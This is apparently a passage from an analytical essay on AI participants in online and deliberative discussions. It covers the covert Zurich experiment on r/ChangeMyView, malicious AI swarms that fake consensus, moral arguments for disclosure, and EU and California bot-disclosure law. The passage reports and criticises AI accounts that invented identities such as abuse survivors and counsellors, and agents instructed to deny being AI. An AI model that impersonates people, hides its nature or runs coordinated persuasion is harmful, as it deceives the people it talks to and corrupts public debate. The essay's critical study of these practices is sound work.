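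The experiment in which 221 students shared memories of Thanksgiving gave the opposite result for the human participants. Their posts had an average similarity of 0.40 in threads without AI, 0.30 in threads with generic agents and 0.31 in threads with persona agents. Students in the human-only threads wrote a lot about football and meals with friends, while those in threads with AI also brought up games, films and other holidays.

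The AIs' replies may explain the difference. In human-only threads, 63 per cent of the people who posted received no reply, compared with 27 per cent in threads with generic agents and 21 per cent in threads with persona agents. More than half of the AI comments included a question. When one student recalled a dog eating the holiday dinner, an AI asked whether there was enough left to salvage, and the student came back to finish the story. Questions like this can draw out details that only the person asked could supply.

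Chakraborty and colleagues told all the students in the consent form, including those in threads without AI agents, that agents might take part, but did not label individual comments as AI. The experiment therefore tested AI participation under a general notice and cannot show whether labelling each comment would have reduced the benefit. Each average also comes from only three threads, so one unusual thread could account for much of the gap. A wider range of holiday memories also doesn't show that the range of arguments about a policy would widen.

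The result can be reconciled with Chen and colleagues'. AI wrote about a third of the comments in the Thanksgiving threads that included it, and Chen and colleagues' groups that were one-third AI also produced less similar text than the all-human group. Chen and colleagues treated the lower similarity as a failure to agree, while Chakraborty and colleagues treated it as breadth. Either interpretation can be right, depending on the group's goal. An assembly needs many considerations while it explores a problem and a shared text when it writes its recommendations, so an AI that helps at one stage might hinder it at the other.

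### Looking for common ground or for missing views

An AI's instructions can also affect whether a group's opinions converge. *Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, examines group polarisation, in which a group that leans one way before a discussion leans further that way afterwards. One explanation is that members hear more arguments for the side they already favour. Another is that they adjust their views to gain the others' approval.

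Sixteen students in four groups discussed two Dutch climate policies, compulsory energy improvements to homes and more wind farms in the North Sea. Each group had one session with each of two AIs. The chat paused every two and a half minutes for a message from the AI. The "supportive" AI summarised the discussion and pointed out common ground. The "deliberative" AI compared the discussion with profiles built from a survey of over 12,000 people, chose a type of person whose views were missing, and argued from that person's point of view.

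With the supportive AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. The clearest case was a group in which three of the four members initially opposed the policy. With the deliberative AI, most groups became more moderate. Students said it helped mainly by adding arguments, and less by making it easier to disagree with the others.

These results are only suggestive because the study had just four groups, and Xia and colleagues call them descriptive. There was also no session without AI, so the shift seen with the supportive AI might have happened without it. The study still identifies a risk in looking for common ground, which in a one-sided group is likely to be on the majority's side. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) proposes, based on a simulation, that an AI has more influence when the people in a group offer fewer different viewpoints.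 If so, like-minded groups would be the most sensitive to an AI's instructions. They could not learn from a label reading only "AI" whether it was looking for agreement or for objections.

### Swarms that imitate a majority

Unlike these studies, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) considers operators who intend to deceive people about public opinion. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Older bot networks could often be detected because they posted the same text at the same time, but a swarm can post a different message from each account.

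Such a swarm could join several communities and make the same position seem popular in all of them. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people revise their opinions more to match what they think their peers believe than in response to evidence. Someone may find agreement among a gardener, a veteran and a student more convincing than three posts from one campaign, even if a single operator runs all three accounts. That person may then repeat the view, adding real support to the false consensus.

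Much of this is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional, and they acknowledge that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout from the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, when 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content. But they argue that AI removes limits of cost and speed that held back campaigns run by people.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, simulated such a campaign with 200 AI stand-ins for people, based on Reddit users' profiles, and 80 added agents that argued against the majority view. The share opposed to capitalism rose by 33.2 percentage points, but the share opposed to feminism rose by only 0.5 points. When the researchers removed the added agents early, opinion on abortion largely returned to where it would have been without them. When they removed them after 30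 rounds, much of the shift remained. If real forums behave the same way, exposing a swarm late might not undo its effects. However, Fadel and colleagues' experiment suggests that AI stand-ins give up their assigned views far too easily to predict how much people's opinions would shift.

### What a label lets readers do

A label on each AI account lets readers discount voices that are not independent. Suppose that ten residents and ten AI accounts comment on the bus lane. The residents' errors are independent, while the AIs' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another and none with the residents'. A reader who cannot tell the accounts apart and counts all 20 equally gets an average worth:

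20² ÷ (10 + 10 × 5.5) ≈ 6.2 independent voices

This is less than the ten residents would count for on their own, so the unlabelled AI accounts have made the reader's estimate worse. With labels, the reader can count the ten AIs as 1.8 voices and add them to the residents' ten, for a total of 11.8. If the AIs are campaigning, the reader can ignore them as evidence of public support and still consider their arguments.

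The label has to be specific enough to allow this. If ten accounts are labelled only "AI", readers cannot tell whether they belong to ten operators or one. Naming the operator would reveal the most obvious dependence between accounts. Naming the model as well would help less than one might expect, because in each of the three most closely correlated pairs in Kohli's panel, the models came from different companies.

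Labels cannot stop an AI's wording from spreading. Once a member repeats a phrase from a labelled AI, the next reader sees it under a human name. Members of the groups with Alex took up its arguments in this way. In Chen and colleagues' group with eight AIs, the AIs contributed more than their share of the final vocabulary, scoring 0.61 on a measure where 0.5 is proportional. *The Deliberative Deficit* cites research showing that people who write with AI shift towards more uniform language, which a label on an AI account would not reveal. A group that wants to keep its members' own words could ask them to write down their views before they read anything by an AI.

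The operator of a malicious swarm of AI-run accounts will not label them as AI. Schroeder and colleagues propose "AI shields", tools that would estimate how likely a post is to come from a swarm and let users hide or downgrade it. These tools would rely on signs of coordination, but real movements also show such signs when hundreds of supporters post on the same afternoon. Platforms could instead require proof that each account belongs to a person. But many people lack identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and dissidents may need to stay anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people verify themselves and still post anonymously. This would make large swarms more expensive, but a verified person could still paste in AI text.

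### Limits on AI's share of a discussion

Forums and organisers could also limit how much of a discussion comes from AI. The effect would depend on what they count.

| What the limit applies to | What it helps prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accounts | AI members outnumbering people | One AI that posts constantly |
| Share of comments | AI text crowding out human text | One AI comment that everyone sees |
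| Share of what readers see | A few AI comments dominating attention | AI wording that people repeat |
| Accounts per operator | One operator posing as many people | Several operators using similar models |

The evidence does not support a single safe percentage of AIs in a group. In Chen and colleagues' game, three AIs in a group of 24 helped people agree, while eight disrupted agreement unless they ran on a weaker model. In He and colleagues' simulation, 20 AIs among 200 stand-ins for people had no detectable effect on opinion about abortion, but 40 did. Yet in a population of 50, a single AI whose posts everyone saw raised the share of the population on its side from 10.4 to 42.9 per cent. If people responded even partly in this way, a limit on the number of AI accounts would give little protection on a platform that promotes the most popular posts.

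Chen and colleagues recommend a low share of AI for deliberation and a moderate share for brainstorming, where early agreement can be a problem. The formula for effective voices gives another reason to keep the number low. With a correlation of 0.5, one AI counts as one voice, two count as 1.3 and three as 1.5. Each extra AI therefore adds very little independent judgement, but makes the side it supports look one member larger. A small group that wants an AI to raise missing arguments has little reason to admit more than one.

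On a large forum, limiting what readers see would address the problem most directly, but only the platform has the data to do this. All of these limits also depend on knowing which accounts are AI, so an operator who conceals an AI avoids the limits as well as the label.

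## The moral arguments for disclosure and for concealment

People sometimes conceal an AI from a group for reasons they believe are good. Researchers at the University of Zurich did so between November 2024 and March 2025, when they secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which does not allow undisclosed AI. The forum's 3.8 million members post opinions and invite others to argue against them. A poster whose mind changes awards the successful reply a "delta".

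### The r/ChangeMyView experiment

The researchers wanted to measure how persuasive AI is among people who do not know they are in an experiment. Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the system. In the generic version, language models received only the post they were answering. In the personalised version, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third version used a model trained on replies that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it roughly 15 minutes later.

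| Source of the replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13 to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12 to 23% |
| AI trained on successful replies | 9.0% | 5 to 14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2 to 3% |

The difference between the personalised and generic replies is small enough to be due to chance, so the draft gives no good evidence that profiling people made the AI more persuasive.

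The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but dropped 583 that were later deleted, which weakens their comparison with humans. Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, argues that this could explain the whole effect, if the posts that survived were those where the AI did best. That claim seems too strong. If each of the three versions wrote about a third of the remaining 478 replies, roughly 70 of those replies earned a delta. Even if none of the replies to the missing posts would have earned one, the rate would be 6.6 per cent, more than twice the human figure.

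The other weakness, which is harder to correct, is that the AI's instructions banned lying about facts and real events but allowed it to make up a persona and past experiences. Willison points out in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the results may therefore show that invented stories have an advantage over true ones, whoever writes them.

The AI used this permission freely. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, one account described itself as a male survivor of statutory rape, another criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third said it worked at a domestic violence shelter. A researcher reviewed every comment, but the plan Munger quotes allowed the review to take place shortly after the comment was posted. Under the plan, the team would also delete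 any comment that mentioned being AI-generated.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments. About 43 per cent claimed an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma, and 65 per cent appealed to personal experience. Three quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research, and 93 per cent disagreed with or corrected the other person. Earlier studies of human comments on the forum found fewer appeals to authority and a more even balance of agreement and disagreement. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI with people in the same threads, and the archive does not show which version wrote which comment, so we cannot tell from their analysis whether the AI received deltas because of the invented identities.

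The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025) told the forum about the experiment on 26 April and said that the moderators would have refused permission. The moderators had complained to the university and asked it to apologise and advise against publication. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but defended publication, calling the risks "minimal" and the insights important. Reddit then banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

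The university's ethics committee foresaw problems and advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Its advice was not binding. The moderators say the team later switched from the values-based arguments the committee had approved to personalised ones without consulting it again.

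### Which wrongs depended on the lies

Critics objected to several things at once. The table lists each objection separately and shows whether it would still apply if the AI accounts had given only arguments and never described themselves.

| Objection | What the researchers did | Without lies about the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| No consent to research | Experimented on members without asking them | Remains |
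| Profiling | Inferred personal traits from members' past posts | Remains |
| Impersonation | Invented survivors, counsellors and others | Disappears |
| Broken forum rules | Knowingly ignored the ban on undisclosed AI | Remains |
| Undisclosed AI | Let members believe that people were writing | Remains |

Removing the lies would have made the experiment much less harmful, but most of the objections would still apply. Nobody could have confided in an AI posing as a trauma counsellor, and no false testimony about rape or racism would have entered the debate.

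Several of these have little to do with AI. Students who posted scripted arguments by hand would also have needed members' consent to the experiment, and could also have misused their personal details. But the lack of consent does not seem to explain all the anger. In 2012, Facebook altered users' news feeds for a week without asking, to see whether this changed what they posted. Casey Fiesler, who studies ethics and online communities, says in The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) that people were upset about that too, but the Reddit case "felt a lot more personal".

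To isolate undisclosed AI, imagine a hobbyist who runs a bot on a forum with no rule about AI. The bot collects no data, never mentions itself and posts only arguments that readers can check. All that remains to object to is that readers think a person is writing. Four claims could explain why this is wrong:

- People are entitled to agree to the terms of a discussion, including whether they are talking to other people.
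- Nobody should influence them by exploiting a false belief.
- Somebody should be answerable for what is said.
- When a group makes a decision, its members should have equal standing as people who will live with it.

### Consent to the terms of discussion

Whether people give a discussion their time and attention, or reveal private things in it, can depend on who they think is there. Logan MacGregor, a moderator of r/ChangeMyView, had left most other social media before finding what he called "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas". He said the experiment that secretly deployed AI bots there left him feeling violated (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). One argument for disclosure is that MacGregor had agreed to debate with people, and the researchers changed those terms without telling him.

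However, consent would be impossible if it required knowing every relevant fact. Nobody who joins an anonymous forum knows everything about the other members. An account may belong to a paid lobbyist or a teenager, and few people think that the other members' consent is invalid because the account's owner didn't disclose this.

A more modest requirement avoids this problem. Consent needs to cover only facts that would change many people's decision to take part and that they could reasonably expect to be told. The use of AI seems to meet the first condition, since Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that fewer Germans wanted to join a deliberation that AI would help to run. Whether it meets the second depends on the setting. Members of r/ChangeMyView could expect disclosure because a rule required it, and members of a citizens' assembly could expect it because they have been told that organisers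 drew the others by lot. Users of the hobbyist's forum have been given no such assurance, so the argument from consent depends on what they generally expect.

### Deception and sincerity

The argument from deception holds that using a false belief to change people's minds bypasses their judgement, even if they would still have joined the discussion had they known the truth. This argument applies whether or not anyone made them a promise.

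Habermas's theory of communication explains what the false belief might be. He held that someone who is trying to reach an understanding with others implicitly claims that their statement is true, appropriate and sincere. Listeners can dispute the first two claims with reasons, but they can test sincerity only by watching whether the speaker's later conduct fits. If a resident says she would give up her parking space for a night bus, her neighbours can see whether she does. If an AI says the same, they have no later conduct to check, because it has no parking space to give up.

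A defender of the hobbyist could answer that sincerity matters less in a debating forum. Top-level replies on r/ChangeMyView must challenge the original view, so readers can expect some people to argue a side for practice. If an AI offers a point about bus timetables without claiming to believe it, it makes no false claim about its convictions.

This answer works for the point about timetables, but the reader may still be wrong about what a reply can achieve. Someone who spends half an hour writing a careful reply usually hopes to change another person's mind, or at least to make that person think. The bot can keep the conversation going partly because its readers believe this is possible. By not disclosing that it is an AI, it therefore exploits a false belief, even if every sentence it posts is true. This is a lesser wrong than inventing a rape survivor, but it grows with the effort and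 trust people put into the exchange.

### Kant's test for secret plans

Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if the policy behind it could not succeed once everyone knew about it. For example, a state that intends to break its treaties whenever its safety requires must keep this policy secret, because other states would otherwise avoid an alliance with it or join forces against it.

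The Zurich experiment does badly on this test. Its policy was to let members mistake AI comments for human ones so that they would react naturally. The researchers told the moderators that disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible", and the moderators say they would have turned the study down.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant's test applies to the maxim, meaning the general policy, and not to each action under it. A surprise restaurant inspection fails if the inspector phones ahead, but a city can openly say that it sends inspectors without warning, and the inspections still work. Similarly, a forum could announce that some accounts are unlabelled AI without saying which. Kant's test rules out concealing the practice, but it may allow the forum to conceal which accounts are AI.

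Passing Kant's publicity test does not prove that a policy is fair. Kant observed that someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide their plans. A dominant platform could announce that it will fill its forums with unlabelled bots, and most users might stay because their friends are there. Kant was also writing about law and relations between states, so applying his test to an online forum extends it.

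### Counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried more about widespread deception than about any single case. In a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length, he called AIs that pass for human "counterfeit people" and wanted to outlaw both making them and passing them along. He compared them to forged banknotes, which harm whoever is left holding them and, if there are enough of them, make people distrust real money too. He expected the damage to human trust to be "enormous" even if people learned to detect the fakes, and proposed watermarks like the patterns that protect most of the world's currencies.

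Some readers thought that calling chatbots counterfeit people conflicted with Dennett's own philosophy of mind. He held that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps to predict what it does. If this works for a chatbot, they argued, it is unclear what is counterfeit about it. Other philosophers replied that Dennett never said that everything with beliefs is a person, so a system could have beliefs in his sense and still be falsely passing for a person.

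The banknote comparison is also weak because a forged note loses all its value once detected, whereas a sound argument remains sound after readers learn that an AI wrote it. But concealed AI can devalue everything in a discussion that depends on a person being behind it, such as testimony, sympathy and the sense that others are listening. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, raised this concern about r/ChangeMyView in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*: "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?"

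One reader of the article replied that this trust was already misplaced, so the experiment had helped people by breaking it. The reply has some merit, because it is dangerous to believe that every account is human if some are not. But Yan and colleagues' experiment showed that suspicion also falls on humans, so people who had deceived nobody would suffer much of the harm from lost trust.

John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, argues that whether counterfeit people are bad is open to debate, though he accepts that many of the concerns are legitimate. Dennett's argument supports a general rule better than it supports judging the hobbyist harshly. The hobbyist's one bot does little damage to trust, but every operator can say the same about their own bot, which is the case for a rule.

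### Someone answerable for what is said

In a deliberation, people can ask a speaker to defend a claim, correct it or apologise for it. An AI can produce a defence or an apology, but it does not lose a friend or a reputation if it was wrong. Whoever runs the AI is responsible for what it says, and concealing the AI hides that anyone else is involved. A member of r/ChangeMyView who felt hurt by the supposed trauma counsellor would have complained to the counsellor, not knowing that researchers were running the account.

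Anonymous people are hard to hold responsible too. They can insult someone, delete the account and come back under a new name. But most have only one or two accounts and are somewhat attached to them, so they lose something if they are banned. The Zurich team started with 34 accounts. Reddit hid the posts of 21 within two weeks, and the team carried on with the other 13. A person determined to cheat could do this by hand, but AI makes it easy to keep many accounts active.

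The argument from accountability therefore supports more than a label. Readers who see "AI" beside a name learn that somebody else is responsible, but not whom to contact. The argument does not, however, require publishing the operator's name, which could expose the operator to threats. One of the Zurich researchers told a colleague that the team had received dozens of death threats. Moderators could hold the name and pass on complaints, so that the operator would be answerable without being publicly identified.

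### Equal standing

An assembly gives each member an equal say because each will live with the result, or represents others who will. An AI that secretly poses as a member gets the same say without living with the result. Suppose that seven residents are split four to three against a housing scheme, and an AI posing as an eighth resident supports it. The vote now looks tied. Even if the AI never votes, it takes up an eighth of the discussion when everyone speaks equally, and the others may make concessions to win its support.

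Assemblies already listen to people who will not live with the result, such as a traffic engineer from another city or a professional facilitator. Excluding a useful AI because it is not a resident would therefore be odd. But members know the engineer's role, so they can learn from her without counting her as one of the people whose agreement they need. Equal standing therefore requires an AI to have a declared role, but does not by itself exclude AI.

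This argument is weakest on an open forum, where no decision follows and anyone may take part, even a reader in Zurich arguing about American gun laws, so it adds little to the case against the hobbyist's bot. In a body that votes, it may be the best reason for disclosure, because it applies even to an AI that is otherwise honest and persuades nobody.

### Whether arguments should stand on their content

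The case for concealment starts from the ideal, shared by supporters of deliberation, that the better argument should win. An argument's quality depends on its premises and logic, not on who makes it. An AI label draws attention to the speaker, so a group that never sees one may come closer to the ideal. One commenter at Retraction Watch made this point by asking why it should matter that an AI wrote the words when the words had the effect.

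This is right for many contributions. If someone says that a bridge plan leaves out the cost of maintenance, members can check the plan. But the value of personal testimony depends on who gives it. Jaidka and Ahmed found that about two thirds of the AI comments on r/ChangeMyView appealed to personal experience, so the force of those comments depended partly on a speaker who didn't exist. If only content matters, there is no reason to invent a persona, so the argument from content counts against most of the experiment.

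The argument is stronger for the hobbyist's bot and for Alex, which raised points that members could weigh for themselves. But the AI also selects which points to raise, and twenty accurate arguments for a stadium can mislead a group if the speaker has left out every argument against it. Members who know that a campaign runs the speaker can look for the other side. A supporter of concealment could require the AI to make a balanced selection, but members who do not know that the AI exists cannot check whether it has done so.

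### Anonymity

Few people object when humans hide who they are. Friess and Eilders concluded that anonymity may encourage participation. An employee can criticise a local factory under a screen name without risking her job. If humans may withhold their name, sex, age and profession, it can seem arbitrary to require an AI to disclose that it is an AI.

Secrecy has also helped people to practise equality. *Publicity and Secrecy* discusses Habermas's account of the secret societies of the Enlightenment. In the authoritarian states of the eighteenth century, members of these societies could talk freely and as equals only because they met in secret.

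Both examples involve people who need protection, since the employee could lose her income and the members of a secret society could face action by the state. Labeling an AI exposes nobody to this kind of danger, because its operator can remain as anonymous as any other user. The secret societies also hid their discussions from outsiders, whereas a concealed AI hides what it is from the people it is talking with, the same people the secrecy was meant to serve.

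The argument for concealment is stronger when a vulnerable person speaks through an AI. The junior members in Lee and colleagues' experiment sent their objections through a chatbot because they were afraid to voice them. But they only needed to conceal their own part in the message, and the chatbot could do that while everyone knew it was an AI. A dissident who fears that readers will ignore an AI's message has a better case for leaving out the label, but the justification is then that readers discount AI messages unfairly.

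### Unfair discounting and better reasoning

If a group would dismiss a good point because an AI made it, leaving off the label could work like the screen in an orchestra's blind audition, which keeps a player's sex or appearance from influencing the judges. This argument assumes that people take a point much less seriously when it is labelled as coming from an AI, and the evidence for that is mixed. Walsh reports that people may even find an unwelcome argument more credible when it comes from an AI. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI label on a short nutrition text made no meaningful difference to its ratings. That result is weak evidence that people are fair to AI, though, because only about 42 per cent of those who read the labelled text reported seeing any source.

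Concealing an AI also differs from a blind audition, where the players and judges know about the screen and agree that it hides something irrelevant to the music. Members of a group have not agreed that it is irrelevant whether a speaker is human. A violinist who loses a job to prejudice suffers an injustice, but an AI with no interests of its own does not suffer one when people discount what it says. Unless the AI speaks for someone, the loss falls on the group, which misses a good argument.

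This argument turns the complaint about fairness into a claim about outcomes, that groups reason better with an AI they do not know about. The Zurich experiment was part of a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation, but it measured success by the number of deltas, which shows that people were persuaded and not that they came to think better. The Atlantic found that one of the AI comments saw some merit in the theory that explosives brought down the World Trade Center, and a delta for that comment would have counted as a success.

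The range of arguments in a discussion or the accuracy of its conclusions would be better evidence. The experiments with Alex measured the range, but they were too imprecise to show whether an unlabelled bot helps more than a labelled one. Without such evidence, an operator who conceals an AI for the good of the group is mostly guessing that concealment helps.

Suppose a concealed AI helps an assembly find a better policy. Some philosophers would say that this justifies the concealment, provided that the benefits outweigh the harm from possible exposure. The usual reply is that people deliberate to reach their own judgement, so nobody should manage their reasoning without their knowledge. Taken too far, that reply would also rule out ordinary choices that organisers don't always announce, such as mixing the seating or letting quiet members speak first. But members would hardly object to a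 seating plan if they heard about it, whereas an operator who expects them to object to an AI has a reason to ask them first.

### Advance consent to unlabelled AI

Organisers can ask first without labelling every message. In blind peer review, scientists assess a paper without knowing who wrote it, but everyone knows that the names have been withheld, and an editor knows them. A deliberating group could similarly agree that some of its members may be AI and that the organisers will keep a list of which ones are. This would meet Kant's test and preserve most of the benefit claimed in the argument from content.

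Researchers already use versions of this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people who had consented to the research debated a human or an AI, and the researchers did not tell them which. Before their experiment on hidden persuasion, Velez and colleagues warned participants that they might encounter persuasive information. Neither experiment required researchers to enter a community that had banned the practice.

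The Zurich team answered that people who have agreed to a study do not behave like people "unaware of persuasive attempts", whom a malicious operator would target. This is a fair point about what experiments with consent can measure. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, but researchers cannot learn from a copy how an unsuspecting poster would react. Even so, the limits of other methods justify covert research only if what researchers could still learn is worth wronging the participants. The bioethicist Angeliki Kerasidou told Ho that high social value can justify deception in research, and stressed that researchers should engage with the communities they study.

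The philosopher Sissela Bok offers a middle way. When a policy cannot work if its details are public, as with war plans, officials can still ask the public to approve that type of secret. A commenter at Retraction Watch applied this idea to the Reddit experiment, suggesting that the researchers could have asked members whether they would accept deceptive posts for research in general. The commenter suspected that most would have refused, and said the researchers could then have started a forum with looser rules. Few people might have joined it, which would show how much the experiment depended on a community that other people had built.

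Consent of this kind has to be fairly specific. Agreeing that some participants may be AI does not mean accepting an AI that claims to have survived abuse, just as agreeing to blind review does not mean accepting invented data. Members also have to notice what they are agreeing to. If more than half of the readers in the experiment that Hedrih describes missed a label on the text they were reading, not everyone will notice a line in the joining instructions. And a group can pressure a reluctant member into agreeing, so people need a way to decline without losing their place, such as joining a table without AI.

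Blind review also hides less than unlabelled AI does, because a reviewer wonders only which scientist wrote the paper, while a member of the group would wonder whether another member is human. In a text discussion among nine people and one AI, each person would wrongly suspect about two of the eight other people of being AI, at the error rate that Yan and colleagues found. A group that agrees to unlabelled AI accepts this mistaken suspicion among its human members, which may be tolerable in a one-hour experiment but much less so in an assembly that meets for months.

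### Disclosure afterwards

Researchers who cannot ask for consent beforehand sometimes explain the study afterwards, in a debrief. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, says this is acceptable only if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify going without consent. Researchers must then tell people as soon as possible, explain why they did not ask, and let them withdraw their data. They also need permission from whoever looks after the community, just as they would need permission from the head of a school to do research there.

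The Zurich experiment failed ethically on several counts. Hurst thinks that having an AI pose as a trauma therapist probably meant the experiment was not low-risk. The team also didn't ask the moderators for permission. It planned a debrief, but members heard about the experiment 40 days after the moderators did, while the moderators waited for the university to respond to their complaint. People who had read the comments and since left the forum may never have found out.

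*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes a more careful procedure. Participants agreed to talk with an AI that had a hidden incentive, and the researchers excluded extreme or illegal topics. At the end of the session, while everyone who had been deceived was still present and could ask questions, the researchers explained what the incentive had been and why they had hidden it.

A debrief can correct a false belief and let people withdraw their data, but it cannot return the hours they spent arguing or make private again what they told an AI posing as a counsellor. It also may not undo the persuasion, since people can forget where an argument came from and still keep the opinion.

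The timing of disclosure matters even more in a group that makes decisions. If an assembly learns after its final vote that one member was an AI, it must either accept a result it may no longer trust or start again. If it learns before the vote, members can reread what the AI wrote, drop any concession they made only to satisfy it, and decide which of its arguments they still accept. The organisers would have to leave time for this review and be willing to hear that members want the AI's contributions struck out.

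## What laws, forums and AI developers require

A group can agree to include unlabelled AI, but its agreement may not make this legal. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required that people know when they are interacting with an AI, with no exception for groups that prefer not to know. Elsewhere the law often covers much less, and the forum's or AI developer's rules may be the only ones that apply.

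### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 divides its duties between providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into use under their own name. Deployers use a system for anything other than private purposes. The first paragraph, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply where the use of AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", or to some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

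The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets these words, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle their meaning. The Commission considers bots on social networks to be covered. It limits the exception for obvious AI to cases with "almost no doubt", such as computer-controlled characters in a single-player game. Providers also cannot rely on the exception if the audience includes people who may find an AI harder to recognise, such as children, the elderly or those who know little about AI. A citizens' assembly drawn by lot will usually include some of these people, so its organisers should not assume that an AI facilitator is obvious.

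The Commission considers several kinds of disclosure insufficient on their own:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
- an ambiguous word such as "assistant"
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs"
- a hidden mark that only software can read

The name "Alex (Moderator)" would not meet this standard. A line in the joining instructions saying that some members may be AI would probably not meet it either, because it does not tell people which messages come from an AI.

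One prominent notice before a person's first interaction is usually enough. Each new person needs the notice, so an announcement on an assembly's first morning would not inform a substitute member who joins on the second day. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice or long conversations with people in distress. It also expects the system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about whether it is one. The agents in Yan and colleagues' experiment, which had instructions to answer "nope, just me here", would have broken this rule in ordinary use.

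AI agents that act for someone have to disclose more. In the Commission's view, they should disclose that they are AI and name the person they represent, so that others know who is accountable. The label "Anna Keller's AI delegate" would do both. But this rule could expose people who use an AI for protection, like the junior members in Lee and colleagues' experiment who sent their objections through a chatbot. The Commission does not discuss anonymous dissent, and its examples are mostly commercial tasks, such as making bookings and negotiating contracts.

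The Act does not cover AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can distinguish an AI from a human in spoken conversation. A covert experiment like the one on r/ChangeMyView might therefore be exempt from Article 50, though research ethics and data protection rules would still apply.

### Published text, deadlines and fines

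Article 50 has a separate rule for text that informs the public on matters of public interest, which include politics, public services and health. Deployers must disclose that an AI generated or manipulated such text, unless a person has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must address the substance and include fact-checking, so correcting the spelling is not enough. If an AI makes substantive changes after the review, the exception no longer applies.

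A 2026 amendment delayed only one part of Article 50. It gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output in a form that software can detect. The duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI started in August as planned.

A voluntary code of practice published in June 2026 helps companies show that they meet the rules on marking and labelling content. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the code does not cover the duty to tell people that they are interacting with a chatbot or agent, so providers must use the guidelines to work out for themselves how to comply with that duty.

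National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Small companies face whichever limit is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €30,000. The limit for EU institutions is €750,000.

### California's narrower test

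California's bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, has been in force since July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the person using the bot also aims to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable.

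Suppose a bot poses as a resident and argues honestly for a bus lane. Its operator intends to mislead people about the bot's identity but does not deceive them about the content of its messages, so the law probably does not apply. It probably would not apply to false claims about the bus lane either, unless the operator wanted to sell something or influence an election. An assembly's vote on its recommendations is unlikely to count as an election.

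The definition of a bot creates another gap. The California Legislature's *CA SB1001*, which introduced the law, defines a bot as an automated account whose posts are wholly or substantially "not the result of a person". ABTL (2019) points out that the law leaves unclear how much human involvement takes an account outside this definition, and that it specifies no penalty. Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* adds that the law gives individuals no right to sue, although regulators or plaintiffs might try to use the state's unfair competition law.

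The California Legislature's bill *CA AB410* (2025) would have closed much of this gap. It covered automated accounts that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, whatever their purpose. Operators would have had to ensure that the bot disclosed what it was at first contact, answered truthfully when asked and did not try to mislead anyone about it. Each violation could have cost $1,000. A committee held the bill in August 2025, and it has not become law.

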